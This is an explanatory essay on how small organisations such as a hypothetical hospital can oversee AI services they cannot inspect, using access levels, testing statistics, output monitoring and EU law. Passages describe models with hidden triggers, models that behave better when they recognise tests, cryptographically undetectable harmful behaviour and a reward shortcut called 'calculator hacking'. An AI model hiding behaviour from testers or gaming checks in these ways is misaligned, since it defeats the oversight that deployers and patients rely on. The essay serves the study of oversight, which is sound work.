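# Whether weak deployers can meaningfully oversee strong models they cannot inspect

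## Who the deployers are, and what they can and cannot see

Most organisations that use powerful AI models did not build them and could not have. A bank, a school district or a hospital pays for a service that runs on somebody else's computers, sends it text or images, and gets text back. Serious mistakes by the service harm the organisation's own customers, pupils or patients, and regulators and the public expect the organisation to have monitored it. How well an organisation can do this without seeing the model's inner workings, and often with few staff, is an open question in AI governance.

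A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whoever built it. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines the word similarly, as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private, non-professional use. A vendor is the company that supplies the model or a product built on it (the Act's nearest term is "provider"). Often there are two vendors. For example, one company trains a general model and another builds it into a product for hospitals. The second company is therefore also a customer, and it sees only part of what it sells. A weak deployer has little money, expertise or bargaining power relative to its vendor. Many deployers are not weak. A large bank with its own AI laboratory, for example, can test what it buys and threaten to change vendors.

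A hypothetical independent hospital with 60 beds buys a service that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what was wrong, what treatment the patient had and which medicines to continue. The service produces 4,000 drafts a year, about eleven a day, and a hospital doctor has to sign each one. A wrong dose in a letter can hurt somebody. Nobody at the hospital has trained a language model, and losing the contract would barely affect the vendor.

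### Two gaps

This hospital faces both a capability gap and an access gap in overseeing the model. The capability gap is the difference in skill between the overseer and the model. The access gap is the difference between what the vendor can see and change in the model and what the deployer can. A deployer can face either gap without the other.

An AI developer that uses its own strongest model to write its software is a deployer with no access gap, because its engineers can inspect the model, alter it and read its training records. They may still face a wide capability gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human could reliably judge whether that code was safe to run or did what the user intended.

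When a clinic buys a service to transcribe dictated letters, any secretary can check a transcript against the recording, so the capability gap is negligible. But nobody at the clinic can find out why the service keeps getting one drug's name wrong, or whether the vendor has replaced the model.

In a hospital, the doctor who treated a patient usually knows more about what happened than any model could learn from the notes. But the model can process two hundred pages of records in seconds, while the doctor has only a few minutes, so the doctor may well be the weaker judge of something like an allergy that a colleague noted three years ago. A more skilled or less hurried reviewer would help with that, but the hospital would still be unable to inspect the model.

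### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sorted the access that an outside examiner might have into levels. They took black-, grey- and white-box access from software security, and added "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company made and uses a system. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes on a given input. Gradients measure how the output would shift if the weights changed slightly, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.

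| Level | What the holder gets | What it makes possible | The hospital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Freedom to design inputs, send them and read the outputs | Test sets; attempts to provoke failures by hand or by automated trial and error | Part of it |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word choice | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide | Usually none |
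| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Far more efficient searches for failures; study of internal mechanisms; retraining to bring out dormant abilities | None |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Checks on data and method; better-aimed tests | Scraps, such as a published summary |

One level of access does not always include the others. An examiner may have all of a model's weights but not know what data it was trained on, or have the full training records but no way to run the model. Casper and colleagues also described "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. This matters because the risk of leaks is a natural reason for a vendor to refuse anything more than black-box access.

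As of January 2024, as far as the public knew, even auditors invited in by leading developers had only black-box access and limited documents such as model cards, which are short published descriptions of a model. A customer such as a 60-bed hospital is unlikely to get more.

It probably gets less. Black-box access in the full sense includes the freedom to choose inputs, and a drafting product may accept nothing except a patient record. Staff who want to try an awkward case would have to invent a patient and put the fake record into the system. The vendor's own instructions and filters also stand between the hospital and the model, and black-box access gives no way to study a filter separately from the rest. When a bad draft appears, the hospital cannot tell which part produced it. Some model vendors have offered word probabilities, or a restricted form of fine-tuning, to customers who write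 their own software. The buyer of a finished product seldom sees either. (Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, which others dispute.)

### Weak supervisors and strong models

Research on how a weak party might supervise a strong one grew out of a worry that future models would outstrip the people who train them, which is a different problem from that of deployers who cannot inspect the models they use. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had no such future model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

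The procedure had three steps. They trained a small model on correct answers to some task and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those faulty labels. Then, for comparison, they trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (ceiling − small model)

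where each term is a score on the task. Suppose the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on weak labels reaches 75%. The PGR is then 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that faulty labels served as well as correct ones.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. When the researchers changed the training to favour confident predictions, the figure rose to nearly 80%. They suggested that the large model already had the relevant abilities from its earlier training, so the labels only had to draw them out. Results were much poorer on reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people will prefer. This task was the closest to how companies steered their products, and Burns and colleagues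 concluded that the standard method would probably scale badly to superhuman models.

They also acknowledged two limitations of the stand-in. Their large models had trained on much human-level work, which may have made human-level performance unusually easy to draw out. And a future model might learn to copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Later theory supports this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error and traced the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Too much training on its labels leads the strong model to fit the supervisor's mistakes as well.

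One part of this carries over to the hospital. Burns and colleagues noted that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the example and come from the supervisor's lack of ability, rather than being random noise. The same should be true of a tired doctor reviewing a complicated chart, who would then be least reliable in the cases where review matters most.

The encouraging result mostly doesn't carry over to deployers, because it depended on retraining the strong model with the weak labels. When a hospital doctor corrects a draft letter, the model doesn't change, and the next draft will have the same fault unless the vendor collects corrections and decides to use them.

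But a deployer has powers that the small model in the experiment lacked. The hospital can refuse the service, narrow its use (for example, by excluding patients on blood thinners), change vendor, or pay for another model to check the drafts. Sometimes it also learns of an error from outside, as when a family doctor calls about an impossible dose. The hospital also has a more modest aim, since it only needs to keep bad letters from being sent and doesn't need to draw out everything the model can do. However, these powers act on whole categories of use and leave the model unchanged, and each is a burden for a small organisation. Changing vendor, for example, means a new contract, new staff training and another round of testing on a product about which the hospital again knows very little.

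### What each tool observes

A deployer has four main tools for deciding when to use those powers, and they differ in what they let it observe.

Probing means sending the model chosen test inputs and judging the answers. The hospital might invent twenty patients with a penicillin allergy and check whether all twenty drafts mention the allergy. It chooses the question and knows the right answer beforehand, but it observes only how the model behaves on a test.

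Output monitoring means checking the outputs a model produces in use, whether people, software or another model do the checking. Because these are real cases, no answer key exists, so somebody has to work out what a letter, for example, should have contained.

An attestation is a document in which a vendor or certifier states that a model or company meets some standard. The deployer sees only this document and has to trust that someone competent checked the right thing recently enough for the statement to still apply.

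A pooled audit is a single examination of a vendor that several deployers commission or rely on together. The auditor sees whatever the vendor agrees to open, which could in principle include white-box access, and the deployers see the auditor's report. Of the four tools, it is the only one that could give deployers evidence from inside the model that someone other than the vendor gathered for them.

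Local evaluation means testing a bought model on the deployer's own cases and outcomes, and it uses both probing and monitoring. The hospital could run last year's discharges through the service and compare the drafts with the letters its doctors wrote and with what happened to the patients afterward.

### When oversight is meaningful

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of a process as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants. The paper is about AI companies that hand their own research over to AI systems, but the definition applies just as well to other processes, such as writing discharge letters. The paper also distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves, because cost or negligence can leave the capacity unused.

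By this standard, a deployer's oversight is meaningful only if the deployer can detect a failure, has the power to act on it, and would in fact act. The hospital could fail to meet any of these conditions. A doctor with ninety seconds for each draft will not notice that the allergy is missing. An IT manager may see errors rising every month but have no authority to switch the service off and no exit clause in the contract. The chief executive may have both the evidence and the authority, but put off the decision until after the winter because suspending the service would put eleven letters a day back on exhausted staff.

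Of these, outsiders will find it hardest to establish whether an organisation would act, because a decision that nobody took leaves little trace. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests what to look for in its guide to the AI Act for smaller companies: a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." The trigger seems especially useful, because a hospital that has written down in advance the error rate at which it will stop using a system will find delay harder to excuse.

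Oversight that fails these conditions can still protect the reputation or legal position of those involved. If it does so without reducing harm, it is cover. Even when a monthly AI committee keeps good minutes, no one can tell from the minutes alone whether the committee is meaningful oversight or cover.

### What European law requires

The AI Act's rules for deployers come close to these conditions. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on a system's use or the kind of product it belongs to. Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities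 without undue delay. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep automatic logs for at least six months.

The wording reflects deployers' limited access. Deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes, and they keep only the logs under their control. Article 13 obliges providers to tell deployers the accuracy found in testing, the known circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks, the human oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance on particular groups of people and information about the training data. This gives deployers a modest legal right to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information, but no right to examine the model.

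None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and Council passed on 8 July 2026, postponed them from the general starting date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital would largely depend on its vendor to learn whether an update had ended the exemption.

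The same regulation obliges initial providers to give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation" to companies that take over the provider's legal role for a system, but not to ordinary deployers. It also softened the one relevant duty that already covers every deployer, whether or not its system is high-risk. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must only take measures to help staff develop it, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level.

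If the invented hospital were in the EU, whether it owed the high-risk duties would depend partly on whether its software fell under the product route. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that route covers a system only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Some hospital software could plausibly meet both conditions. RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, reports that the draft treats emergency triage systems as possible medical devices. Software that drafts discharge summaries is a less clear case. Software that merely makes a service more efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health, as a wrong dose plainly could. Even then, it must be part of a regulated product. If the drafting service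 is neither a medical device nor part of one, the product route does not cover it, however badly an error might hurt a patient. Much then depends on how the vendor has worded the product's intended purpose.

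## What testing by questions can prove

Suppose the hospital sends the drafting service 300 test records, doctors read all 300 drafts, and they find nothing wrong. The service could still be producing bad letters. If it spoils a share p of letters and the tests are independent, one test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and m tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^m. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

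(1 − p)^m = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20) ÷ m ≈ 3/m

For 300 clean tests, 3/m is 1%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but it can't claim anything much lower. At 4,000 letters a year, a 1% rate would mean 40 bad letters.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They credited the formula to Hanley and recommended it for samples of more than 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also rely on the rule when a particular side effect has not appeared in a trial, though it can overstate how often an unseen effect occurs. Likewise, 40 letters is the upper limit the tests allow, and the real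 number might be zero.

### What counts as a test

The formula assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends checking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm when they report none. If the hospital's doctors catch only half of the bad drafts, 300 tests with no reported failures put the limit at 2%, or 80 letters a year.

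The tests also have to be independent. If a hospital invents 30 patients and writes ten versions of each record, it has 300 drafts to read. But if the model succeeds or fails on all ten versions of a record together, the 300 drafts count as only 30 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10%.

This problem affects published figures too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined the zero and near-zero failure rates that AI developers report. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as m in the formula. If a developer reports 0% without a count or a rounding rule, the reader can't tell whether there were any failures, because 0.4% also rounds to 0%.

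Testing is also harder because language models can answer the same input differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

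Testing one draft for each of 300 different patients is still a fair way to estimate the overall failure rate, since in real use each patient also gets one draft. But it does not show that the model is reliable for any particular kind of patient. If the hospital tests one patient on blood thinners and sees the right dose, it has learned very little about whether the dose will be right for the next patient on blood thinners.

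### Looking for rare failures

By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about ln(1/η) ÷ ε tests to have a probability of 1 − η of seeing at least one failure of frequency ε. Srivastava (2026) works this out in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* for a failure that occurs once in a thousand inputs. The failure first appears after 1,000 tests on average, but a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

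A one-in-a-thousand failure would spoil four of the hospital's letters a year. The 3,000 tests to look for it equal nine months of the hospital's output and, at five minutes a draft, would take doctors 250 hours. A one-in-ten-thousand failure would take ten times as long to find and would spoil one letter every two and a half years. Unless the rare failure is very dangerous, a small deployer probably has better uses for the time.

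But for a vendor that serves a thousand such hospitals, the one-in-ten-thousand failure spoils 400 letters a year. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this point about AI developers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers' test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while their models answer billions. A small test can miss such failures even when its queries are exactly like those in real use.

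Their remedy was to estimate the probability that the model would give a bad answer to each test query, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. From 900 queries, they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But most of these experiments used the probabilities the model assigned to words, which the hospital probably can't get. Repeated sampling can replace them, but it costs much more.

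A clean test result still has some value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures that value by how far the result should shift someone's belief between two failure rates. Suppose the hospital thinks the service is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. After 300 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 18%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it drops only to 46%. Kaur calculates that, in a set of 520 tests, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding exactly one when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that.

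Making tests harder can provide more evidence than running more of them. Kaur gives the example of a trial that an unsafe system fails 90% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time. Passing that trial once provides about as much evidence of safety as passing 4,400 ordinary tests for a one-in-a-thousand failure. A trial that both systems fail 90% of the time provides no evidence about safety, despite the high failure rate.

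For the hospital, a good trial might be a two-hundred-page record with the penicillin allergy in a note from three years ago. The hospital could compare two services on fifty such records and learn a lot about which is better. But it could not put those results into the 3/m formula, because most of its patients don't have records like that.

### When tests differ from use

So far the tests have resembled the hospital's ordinary work. Srivastava's main theorem is about what happens when they don't.

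The setup is a model with a hidden condition that certain inputs, called triggers, set off. The model behaves exactly like a safe one on every other input. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the tests and at least a larger share δ of real use. L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester sees m random tests and has to estimate the average harm in real use.

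No deception is needed for this to happen. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to somebody who lives with snow. In the hospital's case, the vendor might have tested its service on records that included hardly any dialysis patients, while a tenth of this hospital's patients are on dialysis. (A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would produce the same pattern.)

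The proof goes as follows. A single test can distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one only if it hits a trigger, and the chance of that is at most ε. The chance that m tests all miss is therefore at least (1 − ε)^m. When they all miss, the two models have produced identical results, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both, although their true levels of harm differ by at least δL. If a coin toss decides which model the tester has, the estimate will be nearer the wrong value at least half the time, and each time this costs an error of at least δL/2. Multiplying these together gives the bound:

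expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The bound applies to the worse of the two cases, and no statistical method can get below it using the test results alone.

Let δ be 0.1 and L be 1, so that the service spoils every dialysis patient's letter and no others. Let ε be 0.0001 and m be 1,000. Then (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, and the expected error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. For the hospital, that is about 90 letters a year. The bound is loose, because if the tests all miss, the tester cannot tell whether the rate is 0% or 10%, and even a guess of 5% is wrong by five points either way. With 30,000 tests the bound falls to about 0.12 points, but few deployers could run that many.

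Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. This should help if failures cluster, as in the dialysis example, where a sensible doctor who saw one bad draft would try more dialysis patients. In the theorem, the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, which removes that advantage because every question has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. The worst-case expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

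This bound depends on ε and not on δ, because triggers scattered at random are as rare in real use as in testing. With the same numbers, it is about 0.002 percentage points, roughly a thousandth of the earlier figure and less than one letter a year. The adaptive result shows that adaptive questioning cannot reliably find a scattered failure, but for a deployer of this size such a failure is small. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testing helps with less contrived models.

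Another theorem shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, someone could build a model whose harmful behaviour no feasible amount of black-box testing would reveal.

### Sampling real use

Srivastava assumes that the black-box tester has no access to real use, as is the case for an outside examiner who tests a model before release. But the hospital has last year's records and can also take a random sample of the letters that the service drafts each week, so the assumption doesn't apply to it.

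Sampling the hospital's own letters removes most of the bound, because triggers are then as common in the sample as in use, and δ replaces ε in the formula. In the dialysis example, 30 random letters, less than three days' output, have a 96% chance of including at least one bad letter. Those 30 letters reduce the bound from 2.3 percentage points to 0.1, and after 100 it is practically zero. Even if an adversary chose the worst δ for a sample of 300, the bound would be only about 0.03 points, or roughly one letter a year. At that point the ordinary 3/m limit matters much more than the theorem.

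The premise also affects how to read Srivastava's case for white-box access. The paper has a theorem on how many samples are enough for a tester with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state to tell whether a trigger has gone off. But this tester, unlike the black-box ones, may also sample real use. By the theorem's formula, estimating average harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 990,000 samples even with a perfect probe. A tester without a probe who drew real cases at random and scored the outputs would need about 18,000, by the standard inequality that Srivastava uses in the proof. Both figures are conservative, and a better analysis of the probe could lower the first. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the white-box tester's advantage comes from seeing real use rather than the model's internal state.

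OpenAI has tried the sampling approach on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often it would occur after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right.

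But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. One behaviour, a kind of shortcut-taking that the researchers call "calculator hacking", was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers attributed their largest errors mostly to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how tools behaved, and much less to changes in what users asked.

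The hospital could do something similar by running last year's records through the service before any doctor relies on it. It would have far fewer cases than OpenAI, but they would come from its own patients, and it would know what had happened to them. A deployer with no past records is worse off. OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, gave outsiders a loose but useful substitute for private usage data. It worked worst where usage had changed most since those conversations took place. WildChat would be little help to a hospital, because ordinary chats don't look much like patient records.

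Sampling can miss failures too rare to turn up in the sample, and it can't cover cases that have not happened yet. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial period can partly correct for differences between tests and use, but not for changes over time. According to Srivastava, if the sample differs from actual use by a share τ of cases, the resulting error can be as large as τL. If the hospital opens a stroke ward and 5% of its letters are now of a kind that its sample did not contain, its estimate of the failure rate could be wrong by up to five percentage points, or 200 letters a year. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the old sample may be of very little use for judging the new model.

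A model could also have a trigger that appears only later, such as a date. No earlier sample would contain it, so the original bound would apply again in full. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern deliberately constructed worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models have such hidden conditions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a deployer should worry about them.

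### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". Queries can reveal failures, but they can't show that none exist. White-box access offers other kinds of evidence. In one of their examples, a model might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only collect examples and look for flattery. If a white-box examiner found that the model's internal state contained no information about the user's politics, that would be stronger evidence that the model could not adapt to them. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models this thoroughly.

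Access to a model's internals also makes testing more efficient, as Angell and colleagues later measured. They altered a model's internal activations so that harmful answers became common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate a probability of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples. A tester who can only repeat the question would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer.

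Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what access an auditor needs at minimum. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design and the finished model. Models that share the same data, procedure or design can still behave differently, so only the finished model gives direct evidence of how it behaves. They conclude that an auditor needs at least black-box access, which also exposes few trade secrets and lets the auditor use the same test on different systems.

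Cen and Alur don't claim that black-box access is always sufficient. For example, it can't show what a developer intended or whether its practices were sound. To decide when an auditor needs more, they treat an audit as a statistical test, which requires a stated assumption about where the inputs come from. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. Once the auditor knows the mix of applicants, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access, because the auditor can estimate those rates by sampling.

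The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues say a guarantee requires additional assumptions, and a known mix of inputs is one such assumption. With black-box access and a good sample, the hospital can estimate how often the service spoils letters for patients like its own, to within about 3/m. These aren't enough to establish whether the model has some dangerous behaviour that no patient record has yet triggered, or why it keeps omitting allergies, and on those questions Casper and colleagues have the stronger case. Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That holds only if the model behaves the same in testing as in use and the vendor doesn't change it afterwards, and they list protection against manipulation as future work.

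Their most useful idea for a deployer is about who bears the burden of proof. If an auditor presumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, ten clean tests give no reason to drop that presumption, and the vendor has no reason to help with more. If the auditor instead presumes that the service spoils at least 1% of letters, ten clean tests are almost no evidence against that, and it takes about 300 to reject it at the usual 5% level. A vendor that wanted the contract would then have a reason to make those tests easy to run.

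## How much a small staff can catch by checking outputs

A service that gets one letter in 200 seriously wrong has a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. If the hospital buys that service, about 20 of its 4,000 letters a year will be seriously wrong, and someone will have to find them.

A doctor signs every draft but may have only ninety seconds for it. Suppose the hospital adds an automatic checker, which could be a set of software rules or a second model. It reads every draft and flags the suspicious ones, and a doctor then spends five minutes on each flagged draft. Four numbers determine how useful this is: the error rate p, the share s of wrong letters that the checker flags, the false alarm rate f (the share of good letters that it flags), and the time t that a doctor needs for each flag. For N letters:

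flags = N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

errors caught = N × p × s

review time per error caught = t × flags ÷ errors caught

If 20 of the year's 4,000 letters are wrong, a checker that flags 80% of wrong letters and 5% of good ones will flag 16 wrong letters and 199 good ones, and miss the other four errors. A doctor who reviews the 215 flagged letters at five minutes each will spend about 18 hours a year, or 67 minutes for each error caught. Reading 215 letters at random would find about one error, and reading all 4,000 with the same care would take 333 hours.

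This assumes that the doctor recognises every error the checker flags. About twelve flags in thirteen are false alarms, so a doctor who has just opened a dozen good letters may well skim the next one. A doctor who misses half of the flagged errors would catch only eight of the 20 in the same 18 hours.

### When monitoring stops paying

With the same checker, the return on the doctor's time depends heavily on how often the service goes wrong.

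| Seriously wrong letters | Wrong per year | Flags per year | Caught per year | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 200 | 350 | 160 | 11 minutes |
| 1 in 200 | 20 | 215 | 16 | 67 minutes |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 202 | 1.6 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.16 | 104 hours |

However rare errors become, the doctor still has at least about 200 flags to review, because correct letters trigger nearly all of them. Whether the review is worth those 17 hours depends on what else the doctor could do with the time. If ten hours of phoning patients on risky medicines would prevent one serious error, phoning becomes the better use of time once fewer than about one letter in 1,900 is wrong.

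One reason to keep the checker anyway is that the error rate can change. If the vendor updates the model and the rate jumps from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20, the doctor, who used to find a real error every seven or eight months, would start finding three a week.

A small hospital gains most from reducing false alarms. If the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, the checker raises 56 flags instead of 215, and staff spend 17 minutes for each error caught. Raising the share of errors caught from 80% to 100% would catch the four faulty letters the checker now misses, but staff would still spend 55 minutes for each error caught.

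The hospital also has to measure these rates. If it tries the checker on 20 letters known to be wrong and the checker flags 16, the true share of wrong letters it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The errors the checker misses are even harder to count. With four bad letters among 3,785 unflagged ones, a random sample of 300 has only a 28% chance of including any. It would take less work to plant errors, for example by altering the dose in 50 good letters, and see how many the checker flags. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, especially if the checker is a weaker model than the one that writes the letters.

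### What the checker has to see

If a draft letter recommends ten times the maximum dose of a drug, or lists a penicillin allergy and then prescribes amoxicillin, a reviewer can spot the mistake from the letter alone. Simple software rules can catch many errors like these.

A draft that lists 5 mg of a drug when the doctor prescribed 2.5 mg looks normal, and so does one that leaves out an allergy. To find those errors, the checker needs the patient's record, which may run to two hundred pages.

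Checking the draft against the patient's record won't catch every error. The draft may repeat a wrong dose that somebody typed into the record, or describe a change of medicine so vaguely that the family doctor stops the wrong one. The hospital learns of these errors, if at all, only when the patient comes back or the family doctor calls.

Suppose five of the 20 wrong letters contain errors visible in the text, 12 contain errors visible only against the record, and three contain errors that only later events reveal. A checker that reads only the letters can find at most five. If it flags four of those and still raises 199 false alarms, staff would spend more than four hours on review for each error caught. A checker that also reads the records can find at most 17, so to catch 16 of the 20 it could miss no more than one of those. A vendor that offers a checker with an "80% detection rate"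 should therefore have to explain which errors it counted.

### Checking before and checking after

The 215 flags a year come to about four a week, or 20 minutes of review. Staff can do this before the letters go out, which is the only time a check can keep a wrong dose from reaching the family doctor. The main drawback is delay, because a letter that the checker flags on Friday night may wait until Monday, and the patient might see another doctor over the weekend without it. A bank's chatbot, by contrast, has to answer customers within seconds, so only an automatic check can run before the answer goes out.

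Staff who check letters after they go out can use facts that did not exist earlier, such as a readmission. They can still prevent harm if somebody phones the family doctor before the next prescription. But delay does more harm when many errors have the same cause. If an update spoils the letter of every dialysis patient, a tenth of the total, about 33 bad letters go out between monthly reviews, compared with about eight between weekly reviews. The hospital can do some checking before letters go out and some afterwards. It can hold the flagged letters, and regularly read a random sample of the others along with the letters of patients who were readmitted.

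The AI system itself could also decide when a person should look. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which, at each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati worry that people may come to trust an agent too much, or that its decisions may become too complex or numerous to check. They prove that, under certain assumptions about costs and rewards, when an agent gains by acting alone more often, the human is no worse off. In simulated office and household tasks, training two language models to play the two roles reduced safety violations.

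A drafting service that flagged its own doubtful letters would work in a similar way. It could save a small staff a lot of time, but the hospital cannot set the model's rewards or train it to flag them. Staff would not give extra reading to a wrong letter that the model left unflagged, so the hospital would still need a separate checker.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A checker usually scores each letter, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be to trigger a review. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

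Conformal prediction, a family of methods, can set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the hospital scores 19 letters known to be seriously wrong and sets the threshold at the lowest of those scores. If the next wrong letter comes from the same mix as those 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has at most a one-in-20 chance of scoring below all the others and being missed. If the hospital uses the fourth-lowest score instead, the chance of a miss is at most four in 20, which gives the 80% chance of a catch in the earlier example.

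The guarantee does not cover false alarms. It also fails if the 19 known letters are unusual, which they probably are, because somebody has already noticed their errors. Errors that nobody noticed may score much lower.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the assumption about a stable mix by adjusting the system after every decision. Their method needs a safe fallback, which for the hospital might be a letter that a doctor writes from scratch. Several overseers, such as small language models, score each available option. The method then works as follows:

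1. For each option, add up how far each overseer's score differs from its score for the fallback. This total is the penalty Δ.
2. Choose the option with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its usefulness and λ is the current level of caution.
3. See whether the outcome was bad (ℓ = 1) or fine (ℓ = 0).
4. Replace λ with λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the target rate of bad outcomes and η sets the size of the adjustments.

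With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen good outcomes therefore cancel one bad one, which is the ratio a 5% target allows.

The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. After T decisions, λ has moved by η times the number of bad outcomes minus αT. But λ can't rise without limit, because above some level, λ̄, the method always chooses the fallback, which by assumption never causes harm. If λ starts at λ₀, this gives:

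bad outcomes ≤ αT + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

The bound holds even if someone chooses the cases to cause trouble. As T grows, the last two terms matter less and the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below α.

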